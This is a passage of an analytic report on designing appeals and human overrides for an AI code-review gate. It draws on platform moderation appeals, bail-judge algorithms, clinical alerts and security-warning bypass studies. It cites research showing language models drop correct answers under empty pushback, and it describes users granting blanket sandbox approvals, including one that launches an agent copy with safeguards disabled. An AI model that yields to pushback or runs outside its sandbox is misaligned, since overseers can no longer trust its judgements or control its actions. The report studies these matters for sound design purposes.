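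The appeal form matters too. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence. Meta has agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). These commitments became binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), points out that Meta has averted a threatened fine while unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

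Without a text box for the person appealing, the second judge sees only what the first one saw. He can catch an error in reasoning but can't learn a missing fact, and in code review the missing fact is often the entire argument for the appeal, as it is for the shop's engineer.

If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take it to an independent dispute settlement body of her choice that a national regulator has certified. If she wins, the platform pays the fees. If she loses, she doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless she acted in bad faith. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court.

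Article 23 of the Act also requires a platform, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who keeps sending manifestly unfounded ones. An engineering team is unlikely to need such a formal rule for people, but it may need one for AI agents, which can appeal every block without tiring.

### How often the second decision differs

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Act began to apply, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal. This arrangement is quite similar to a gate, because a company writes the rules, applies them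 largely by machine, and hears the first complaint itself.

Outside bodies overturn decisions more often than internal reviewers do. The European Commission counts over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that outside bodies reviewed in the same half-year, and the platform lost 52% of the closed cases. Outside bodies probably see stronger cases, because they hear from users who lost the first time and still thought it worth continuing. The higher rate therefore doesn't by itself show that internal reviewers favor their own company.

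The most detailed figures come from one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, which people can use for free. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit. The results below are for cases where its staff could read the disputed material.

| What the user challenged | Cases decided on the material | Platform's decision overturned |
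|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove someone else's post | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

Removing a post is the closest of these to a block. The rate was similar across the large platforms, at 55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram. These rates don't mean that platforms get half their removals wrong, because people appeal only some removals, and those aren't a random sample.

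The table leaves out most of the centre's more than 10,200 decisions. In 7,378 of them, the platform never supplied the material, so the user won by default. Counting those, users won 88% of the time, but a default doesn't show who was right. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* notes that the centre's earlier headline figure, an overturn rate of more than three-quarters, also included such cases. It adds that the centre started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board.

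Winning by default does a user little good when the decision isn't binding. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of them. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, and others sent the text of the user's profile, which didn't help. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 disputes about posts left online, and the centre knows of only a handful in which the platform carried out the decision.

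A software team can avoid both problems easily. The repository already holds the exact version of the code, so the gate can automatically attach it to every appeal, along with the finding and the list of files the reviewer read. The team can also let the judge's ruling change the status check directly. If the judge has to ask the security team to lift the block, and the security team is busy, the engineer's work stays blocked even after a successful appeal.

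The judge also needs options besides upholding or lifting the block. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre overturned the removal but recommended showing the photo only to adults, and Meta restored it in March 2026. A judge in code review might similarly allow a change provided the new search box accepts only letters and digits until someone has checked the remaining routes.

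### One ruling for many cases

Appeals Centre Europe decides individual disputes and makes no general observations about policy, whereas Meta's Oversight Board focuses mainly on policy. Meta created the Board and funds it through a trust, and users can go to it after they have exhausted Meta's own appeals.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions for 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. According to the Board's *Frequently Asked Questions*, members choose cases that are complex, globally significant and raise problems affecting many users. The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, according to *How we do our work*. Meta must respond to a recommendation publicly within 60 days, but it can reject it.

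The Board had made 317 recommendations by the time of that report, which places 74% of them in a generous category that covers those Meta has implemented, is working on, or describes as things it already does. Published information confirmed full or partial implementation of 107, about a third. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

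Changing a rule can fix removals that would be impractical to fix one appeal at a time. For example, Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. No other single word led to more removals under its rules. The Board advised allowing the word where a post shows no sign of violence and doesn't praise the designated person or group, and Meta changed its policy. The daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. That figure compares the months before and after the change, so news events could explain some of the rise.

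The Board's decisions also suggest that Meta examined cases more closely when a body it had to answer to was watching than it had during the first round of appeals. Nearly half of the Board's 2024 decisions (31 of 65) were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses itself after the Board brings a case to its attention.

Unlike the Board, which selects its cases, a gate owner should decide every appeal, because an engineer with a blocked release needs an answer even if her case is routine. The owner can keep these decisions short and reserve careful, general rulings for findings that recur. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that public regulation should combine an impartial second look, published timelines, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the outcome. Abiri also doubts that a court-like procedure can justify a private company's power over public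 speech. That objection is weaker at work, where few people dispute that an employer may set conditions for merging code.

When a ruling changes a rule, the gate owner can run the reviewer again on every open block of the same kind, which helps people who never appealed. But a bad ruling affects just as many blocks. If the judge accepts the upstream check without hearing about the import job, every later change gets through by the same argument. Before changing the reviewer's instructions, the owner should test the new version on old blocks that turned out to be right and count how many it would let through.

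### Screening before publication

App stores are closer to a merge gate than social media is, because they judge work before anyone can use it. Google said in January 2025 that it had blocked 2.36 million apps from its Play store in 2024 for breaking its policies. AI assisted in more than 92% of its human reviews of harmful apps.

When Google rejects an app, it emails the developer the reasons and instructions for appealing. It says it will reinstate the app if it made an error and the app doesn't break its policies, so the appeal depends on whether Google was wrong to reject the app, however urgent the release is. If Google rejects an update, the previous version stays in the store. That protects users who depend on the app, but if the update was meant to fix a fault, the fault remains. Google tells developers not to resubmit until they have fixed every violation, which rules out the engineer's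 usual approach of submitting a slightly different version to see if it passes.

Google's announcement gives the number of apps the company stopped, 2.36 million, but not the number of appeals or reversals. A developer therefore can't use it to estimate how likely a rejection is to be mistaken or to judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

### Who bothers to appeal

In his 1995 paper *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the legal economist Steven Shavell asked why courts hear appeals at all when the state could spend the money on making trials more accurate. He argued that the losing side often knows whether the court made a mistake. If appealing costs something, and appeals succeed more often against wrong decisions, only people with good cases will appeal. The second court can then concentrate on a small number of cases, many of which contain errors.

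For a gate, let $B$ be what the author gains if the judge lifts the block, and $c$ what it costs her to appeal. Let $q_w$ be the probability that the judge lifts a wrong block and $q_r$ the probability that he lifts a right one. An author appeals if her chance of success times $B$ exceeds $c$. Only the wrongly blocked authors appeal if

$$q_r B < c < q_w B$$

Suppose a lifted block saves an author two hours, and the judge lifts 80% of wrong blocks and 10% of right ones. (These figures are invented.) An appeal then saves an average of 96 minutes for an author whose block is wrong and 12 minutes for one whose block is right, before counting the time to prepare it. If preparation takes 20 minutes, only authors whose blocks are wrong will bother to appeal. With the shop's 100 blocks a month, 20 of them wrong, and half an hour to judge each, deciding every block again would take 50 hours, while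 hearing only the 20 appeals would take ten.

In this simple form, the model assumes that authors know whether the block is wrong. Often they only have a suspicion. If an author thinks the block is wrong with probability $s$, her chance of success is $s\,q_w + (1-s)\,q_r$, and she appeals if

$$s > \frac{c/B - q_r}{q_w - q_r}$$

With the same figures, the threshold is just under 10%, so she would appeal even if she thought the reviewer was probably right. An appeal that takes 20 minutes therefore deters only people who are nearly certain they have no case. Making it take an hour raises the threshold to 57%, which filters appeals better but is a lot to ask of someone at half past four.

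The gate owner can do better by choosing a task that is easier for people who are right. Writing a reason no longer qualifies, because a false reason takes about as much effort to write as a true one and a language model can draft either in seconds, so $c$ is close to zero. A reproducible test, such as running the exploit attached to the block notice, still separates authors who are right from those who are wrong, because an author whose code is faulty can't honestly show that the attack fails. The gate owner should supply the exploit and the system should generate the list of routes, since an author who picks her own test might choose the one safe route, even by accident.

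### When the wrongly blocked stay silent

Deadlines disrupt this sorting in two ways. If a release matters so much that lifting the block is worth 20 hours to the author, an appeal with a 10% chance of success is worth two hours to her, and even people who know they are wrong will appeal. If the judge won't answer until tomorrow, an appeal can't save today's release, and hardly anybody will appeal. The judge gets either too many cases or almost none, and either way the number of appeals is weak evidence about the reviewer.

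People may also stay silent because they are afraid. An engineer in her second month may worry that disputing a security finding will make her look careless, or that she has missed something obvious. If that worry weighs as much as 80 minutes of work, the total burden of appealing is 100 minutes, more than the 96 that a wrong block would justify. A senior engineer with a weaker case has no such worry, so the gate owner hears mostly about findings that annoy senior people and adjusts the rules to suit the code they write.

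*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes and were asked to imagine that an algorithm had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. They wanted to talk to the officials behind the system, and they wanted help contesting the decision, both from the city and from others in the same position. The study is small, the case was imagined, and landlords facing a city government aren't junior engineers. But the wish for help is easy to apply here. A colleague could file the appeal, several people with the same finding could appeal together, and the author's name could be hidden from the judge where the code doesn't reveal it.

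An easier alternative also keeps people from appealing. Meta now lets users avoid a strike for a first violation of certain rules by completing a short educational exercise. According to the Oversight Board, nearly 3 million people started the exercise in three months, and more than 80% finished it. Those users could have appealed instead. Some had presumably done nothing wrong and chose the exercise because it was quicker, much as the shop's engineer might add a redundant check, so their cases never reached anyone who could spot the mistake.

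### Who should hear the appeal

The easiest option is to have the AI reviewer that made the decision consider the appeal. It can answer within minutes, and if the author supplies a fact it lacked, such as the right version of a library, that may be enough to get the block lifted. But language models tend to change their answers when someone disagrees with them, whether or not the objection is sound.

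In an experiment published in 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues had ten language models answer classification questions and then challenged them with follow-ups such as "Are you sure?", which contain no new information. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%. *Challenging the Evaluator*, a 2025 paper by Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi, found that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it came as a reply in a conversation than when they compared the two positions side by side. Detailed reasoning also persuaded them more often, even when its conclusion was wrong.

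These models are well behind those of late 2026, and current reviewers may give in to pushback less often. But Shavell's condition shows why giving in is so damaging. If pushing back raises the chance of lifting a correct block from 10% to 50%, an appeal is worth an hour to an author who knows her code is faulty, so a 20-minute task no longer deters her. If all 80 authors whose blocks were correct appealed, 40 faulty changes would get through.

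A team can test its own reviewer by objecting to 50 blocks it knows are right, each time with a confident but empty argument. Kim and Khashabi's result also suggests a better way to ask for a second decision. The gate can start a new session and give the model the code, along with the original finding and the author's evidence as two positions to compare, but leave out the author's earlier argument with the model.

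A fresh session of the same model will probably have the same blind spots as the first. A different company's model will share fewer of them, so it can better judge whether the first model misread the code, but it may well also lack any facts the first one lacked.

A peer from a neighbouring team may have those facts, and familiarity with the code matters a lot, as OpenAI's trouble with expert judges showed. Choosing the judge by rota, rather than letting the author choose, makes it harder for peers to trade favours.

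The gate owner has the authority to change the rule but also a reason to defend it, since a successful appeal is a small embarrassment for the team that set up the reviewer. The owner may be the right person to decide whether a check in another service should count, but a poor choice for deciding whether that check exists. The appeal form can include a field for which of these the author disputes, so that disputes about the code go to a peer and disputes about the rule go to the owner.

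*What's the Appeal?*, a 2022 study by Henrietta Lyons and colleagues, used conjoint analysis to work out how much each feature of a review matters to people. Participants repeatedly chose between reviews that differed in who the reviewer was, how the review worked, and how long it took. They generally preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a prompt answer. When asked what made a review fair, they mentioned being properly understood and treated with dignity, but also having the best chance of a favourable outcome. So they preferred a human partly because they wanted to win, and their preference doesn't show that humans judge these cases better.

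Human reviewers are also scarce. Lyons and two colleagues analysed submissions to the Australian government about its AI ethics framework and found many calls for human review. An article from the University of Melbourne describes the worry that there could be far more cases to review than any team could handle. A company with 100 blocks a month doesn't have this problem. For a company with thousands of changes waiting, it makes sense to let a model handle the first appeal, provided that the model can lift only minor blocks by itself and that an author who loses can always reach a person.

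### Time limits and the work in the meantime

Outside appeals in Europe are slow by the standards of a software team. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) notes that the law allows 90 days in normal cases, and the centre took 65 days on average the following year. A removed post stays down during the appeal because the law doesn't suspend the platform's decision while the user contests it. A photograph may still be worth restoring after three months, but it is usually too late by then to restore a post about a recent demonstration or release a fix for orders the shop has already lost.

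The Oversight Board has a separate track for examining urgent cases within days, which it used twice in 2024. A software team could also have two tracks, deciding appeals that affect today's release within half an hour and the rest within two working days. The author should have to name the release, since otherwise every appeal will be marked urgent.

A time limit on appeals has little effect until the team decides what happens when the judge misses it. Keeping the block by default lets the gate's owners ignore appeals without losing anything, while lifting it rewards authors for appealing late in the day, when nobody is free to answer. The team can use the costs from the earlier examples to decide which is worse. In the invented record for the database rule, 62% of findings were right. Lifting such a block without hearing the appeal would cost the shop 0.62 × \$57,000, or about \$35,000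 on average, while keeping it would cost 0.38 × \$3,000, or \$1,140. The block should therefore stay, and the appeal should go to a deputy. For the missing log entry, with the same 62%, lifting the block costs only \$620 on average, so the block should lapse if nobody answers.

A longer wait also makes more work for the engineer. Colleagues keep merging changes to the same files, so after a few days she may have to rework her code to fit theirs. Her new version then needs a new review, which may turn up another problem. The team can spare her some of this work by letting the ruling carry over to later versions as long as the disputed lines and the code paths leading to them stay the same.

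She may not need to wait. If she applies the recommended fix and records that she still disputes the finding, her change can go out at five. The gate owner should still want to hear her appeal, because the same finding will probably block someone else next week, though a court might decline such a case because a ruling could no longer help the person who brought it. The engineer has nothing left to gain and won't spend 20 minutes on evidence, so the gate owner's team should find out who was right.

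## How people use the power to overrule a machine

Overrides and appeals depend on someone being able to tell when the machine is wrong. Economists have tested how well people do this in courts and personnel offices by comparing thousands of human decisions with a machine's advice. Most of the people they studied would have done better to follow the advice.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Each judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores, which an algorithm had calculated from facts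 such as age and previous arrests.

The judges could override the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Let $M_j$ be the share of judge $j$'s released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, and $M_{s(j)}$ the share under the algorithm at that judge's release rate. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

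$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

A positive value means that the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

The second term is hard to estimate, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The researchers could estimate it because the court's rota assigned judges to similar cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the conduct of those defendants shows roughly how the whole group would behave. They extrapolated from these judges to a release rate of 100%, and repeated this for a range of scores.

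On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had similar political affiliations to their colleagues and about as much experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

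The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants but did not become detectably more accurate. A security engineer who has just spent a weekend cleaning up after a leak may well react the same way to the next override request.

A gate owner who wants to give the power to override only to people with good judgement will struggle to identify them. Neither seniority nor how often judges overrode the algorithm predicted who the better judges were. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to rate individuals, so ten overrides a year are far too few to rate a team lead.

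### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test, and software rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

The main measure was how long workers stayed. Half of them left within about 99 days, although the firms had paid for several weeks of training. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* estimates that the test increased average tenure by about 15%.

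After testing began, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. The managers who made the most exceptions had workers who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only because they had noticed something the test missed, those workers should have stayed longer. At the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that exceptions brought in more productive people instead.

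This evidence is weaker than the bail study's. The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks as if she had ignored the test. An unpleasant workplace could explain both the refusals and the early departures. Hoffman and colleagues try to account for differences between applicant pools, but nobody randomly assigned managers more or less discretion.

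### When people know something the machine doesn't

An engineer could fairly reply that she knows far more about her code than a bail judge knows about a defendant. The judges generally decided before the hearing, using the report that contained the scores, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. Beyond the information the algorithm had used, they had little more than a description of the charges, the defendant's address and sometimes an officer's remarks. The engineer may have worked on the order system for months, and she can run the reviewer's exploit to see what happens.

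Research on doctors suggests that expertise only sometimes helps. According to Angelova and colleagues, one study found that most departures from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't apply.

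Human review also helps more when the machine is bad. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that about 85% of the 40,195 claims that the algorithm flagged were false accusations. When people worked with the system, the rate was still about 44%. The two groups of claims may have differed, so human involvement may not explain the whole improvement. But a system as poor as MiDAS leaves plenty of mistakes for even a mediocre reviewer to catch. As an AI reviewer improves, a larger share of an engineer's overrides will be mistakes, even if her judgement stays the same.

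Her override is most likely to be right if she can point to a fact that the reviewer lacked and that someone else can check, such as a test showing that the search service removes these characters. Ten years of writing similar queries is closer to what the judges had, because it gives her confidence but no information about this particular query.

### Alarms that people dismiss by habit

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's other drugs and displays an alert if they might interact. Doctors may see so many of these alerts that dismissing them becomes a routine part of prescribing. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the alerts. The rate in individual studies ranged from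 55.4% to 95.7%.

Many of the alerts may not have mattered, so these figures don't show that doctors are careless. In studies that assessed whether the overrides were appropriate, the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The reasons doctors entered are little help, because the most common were of the type "Will monitor", which a doctor can enter without thinking about the alert. Only five of the 44 studies examined what happened to patients.

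*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explains that false alarms can still do damage by making clinicians override alerts automatically and miss the ones that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. Nurses who get more alerts probably have busier shifts, which could have the same effects.

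Alerts that account for the individual patient seem to be overridden less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes affect how their bodies process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had a previous record of such drugs, which leaves only about 4% for everyone else. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could take it again, or they may have renewed old prescriptions without much thought, and the log would look the same either way.

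#### A nearly unstoppable alert

If people ignore alerts, one option is to stop them from proceeding. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of this approach at two Philadelphia hospitals. The trial, published by Strom and colleagues in 2010, concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

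The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to two groups. If a clinician in the first group tried to prescribe both drugs, the software refused the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. She could get past the block by calling the pharmacist, or by stating that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. For the second group, the hospitals kept their existing practice of having a pharmacist telephone the clinician about the risk.

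The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of 148 similar orders in the other group, so the block was far more effective at changing prescriptions than the telephone calls. The trial didn't compare the block with an ordinary pop-up alert, which a doctor can dismiss with a click.

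At first, the ethics board questioned whether it was right to withhold the block from the second group. It later ended the trial early because four patients in the first group had received a drug late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who needed it as a precaution wasn't prescribed it. Two others waited one day and three days for warfarin. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the blocks had involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had waited for or gone without a drug they needed. Nobody established how many cases of bleeding the block had prevented, so the trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm.

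The measure of success was also flawed, because it counted every order a clinician gave up, even if the patient needed the drug. A gate owner would make the same mistake by counting a redundant check as a fault caught.

The block also lost some of its effect over time. Clinicians complied most in the first three months and steadily less afterwards, although the two groups still differed at the end. A software team that tries out a new gate for a few weeks may therefore overestimate how often people will comply with it a year later.

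#### Making people change the work or give a reason

A hospital in Shanghai uses three levels of force when its software flags a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
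|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | revise it or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | revise it | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital used the alert levels for different problems, so an alert's force may not explain the whole difference. But the gap between 1% and 54% is large enough to suggest that even a small demand on the doctor affects what the doctor does.

When a doctor gave a reason for a flagged prescription, the system forwarded it to a pharmacist if one was online, but issued the prescription if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of flagged prescriptions. Having to give a reason may have made some doctors reconsider, but 97% of the prescriptions for which doctors gave one went ahead.

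"Irrational" in this study means only that a prescription broke one of the software's rules. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray, and flagged prescriptions rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. The increase came from the revised rule, not from worse prescribing. Most of these prescriptions didn't go out as written, so the figures show that doctors comply with a rule but not that the rule is right.

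### Developers who bypass security warnings

In *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (2022), Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues studied a gate at a large software company they call XTech. The gate is similar to GitHub's push protection. When it finds what looks like a password or access key, the developer can remove the secret, abandon the upload, or bypass the block by adding a special piece of text. Developers bypassed 51.4% of the warnings between June 2019 and May 2020.

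The researchers sent a survey to 451 developers who had bypassed a warning in the previous week, and 113 replied. Half in effect blamed the tool, with 44% saying the flagged text wasn't a real credential and 6% saying it had already been in the code. But 36% said the credential was real, including 14% who didn't intend to remove it. Some were short of time, and others thought the risk was low or were working on something that would never ship.

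The survey was anonymous, but these answers come only from people who had bypassed the tool and so had a reason to defend doing it. Other developers may have obeyed a wrong warning and rewritten code that was fine, so the survey doesn't show how well developers in general tell right warnings from wrong ones.

Developers who removed the secret needed an average of 6.6 attempts before the upload went through, compared with 2.6 for those who used a one-time bypass. If the safer option takes more than twice as many attempts, some people will bypass the warning even when they agree with it.

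A fifth of the developers who received warnings accounted for 85% of the exposed secrets. Rahman and colleagues didn't establish why these developers bypassed warnings so often, so this figure alone isn't a good reason to take away their power to bypass. Some may be careless, while others may work on configuration files, which set off more warnings than other code. XTech also runs a second scan to catch real secrets that developers let through at the first check.

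Warnings that don't block anything can go unanswered for years. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a study of 30 open-source Java projects in which developers never dealt with 56% of the security warnings. False alarms are the most common complaint about such tools, mentioned in over two-thirds of the papers covered by *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026). According to *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026), developers also suppress warnings because the message is vague, the tool is badly configured or the fault is in someone else's code.

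Most of this research concerns tools that look for fixed patterns in code. An AI reviewer that can read the whole repository should raise fewer false alarms, giving people less reason to habitually dismiss its findings. But its wrong findings will be more convincing because it can explain them fluently.

### Ways round the check

Some people avoid a tiresome check altogether. Users of OpenAI's Codex can write rules that let certain commands run outside the sandbox without a request for approval. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had approved every command beginning with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so a rule that looks like permission to run one harmless tool permits nearly anything, including deleting files or sending data to another computer. One user had approved in advance a command that starts a second copy of the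 agent with its safeguards turned off.

These users work at a company that builds AI systems and studies their dangers, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main explanation. Many of the requests were for mundane things like contacting a website or running a short script, and each one stopped the agent until somebody answered. A user could end these interruptions with one broad rule.

Avoiding the gate is worse than carelessly overriding it in one respect, because it leaves no recorded decision to examine. The gate's log shows when the shop's engineer overrides a finding, but not when she moves her code to a repository that has no gate. The gate owner may take the lack of entries as a sign that all is well.

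People don't always use an easy way to override a machine. In the warfarin trial, clinicians used the pneumonia exception only seven times, even though it didn't require a call to the pharmacist. Using it meant making a specific medical claim, and most people are more reluctant to lie about a patient than to write a broad rule for their own convenience. A gate that requires an answer to "Which service checks this text?" may benefit from the same reluctance, but one that accepts any typed phrase won't, because people can get past it without lying.

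### When overruling the machine means taking the blame

A team worried about careless overrides may record the name of everyone who overrides a block and inform their manager. People who can see that a block is wrong may then leave it in place because they don't want to be blamed.

Experiments on medical liability show how much a machine's advice can protect a doctor. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to assess a doctor's decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the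 doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

These are the average ratings from the 1,202 Americans in the newer study, arranged by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI's advice |
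|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

A doctor who had followed the AI scored 0.42 points higher than one who had gone against it when the dose and harm were the same. This advantage was clear only for the unusual dose among 248 German doctors, and only for the standard dose among German laypeople.

An engineer who overrides a security block is in a similar position to the doctor in the experiment who went against both the machine and normal practice. Even that doctor's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so people didn't generally condemn the doctor. The experiment used imaginary cases and asked about malpractice, whereas an engineer is more likely to worry about her reputation or her next promotion.

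In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human nearest to it often takes the blame despite having had little control over what it did. This protects the system and the company behind it. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation they didn't understand.

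The person who clicks "override" is easy to identify afterwards. *Don't blame me* (2026) explains that a person is morally responsible for a failure of oversight only if she contributed to it and could understand what was going wrong. The click immediately shows that she contributed, but her ability to understand the problem depends on whether the block notice gave her enough information. After an incident, people may not consider whether she could have understood it.

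Bail judges face the same imbalance. If a judge releases someone who commits a serious crime, the public may hear about it, but if she detains someone who would have done nothing wrong, nobody will ever know. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made them more obedient, but misconduct hardly changed, so their decisions were not noticeably better.

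A machine's advice can also make people more willing to be lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One version of the paper suggests that the advice reduced judges' liability for mistakes, which Albright offers as consistent with the results, not as proven. If the same is true of code review, a reviewer may approve a change more readily when the AI has approved it, because she would share the blame if it fails.

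#### How a block becomes final

The costs from the earlier examples show how fear of blame can stop an engineer from lifting a block that the company would want her to lift. With $p$ again as the probability that the finding is right, the company gains from an override if $p\,C_{\text{defect}} < (1-p)\,C_{\text{delay}}$. But the engineer responds to her own costs. Suppose she expects to feel a share $b$ of the harm from a defect, as blame, and a share $d$ of the harm from a delay. She will override only if

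$$p\,b\,C_{\text{defect}} < (1-p)\,d\,C_{\text{delay}}$$

For the missing log entry, the shop would want her to override, because overriding costs it \$620 on average and leaving the block costs \$1,140. But she will leave the block in place if $b$ is more than about 1.8 times $d$. This can easily happen when the log shows her name beside every override and nobody's name beside the lost orders.

If enough people make this choice, the AI reviewer's decisions are final in practice, even though the override button is still there. The log then contains very few overrides, and managers may conclude that the reviewer is rarely wrong. They may give it more power or stop paying for someone to hear objections. The next engineer who considers an override will find that nobody has used one for months.

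This is compatible with the hospital evidence, where doctors override about four in five drug alerts even though patients can sue them. People in the liability experiments were judging whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. That protects a doctor who dismisses an alert that everyone on the ward dismisses, but not an engineer who makes the team's only override of the year. People may therefore dismiss the same gate's frequent, minor blocks by habit and be afraid to override its rare, critical ones.

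### What might improve people's judgement

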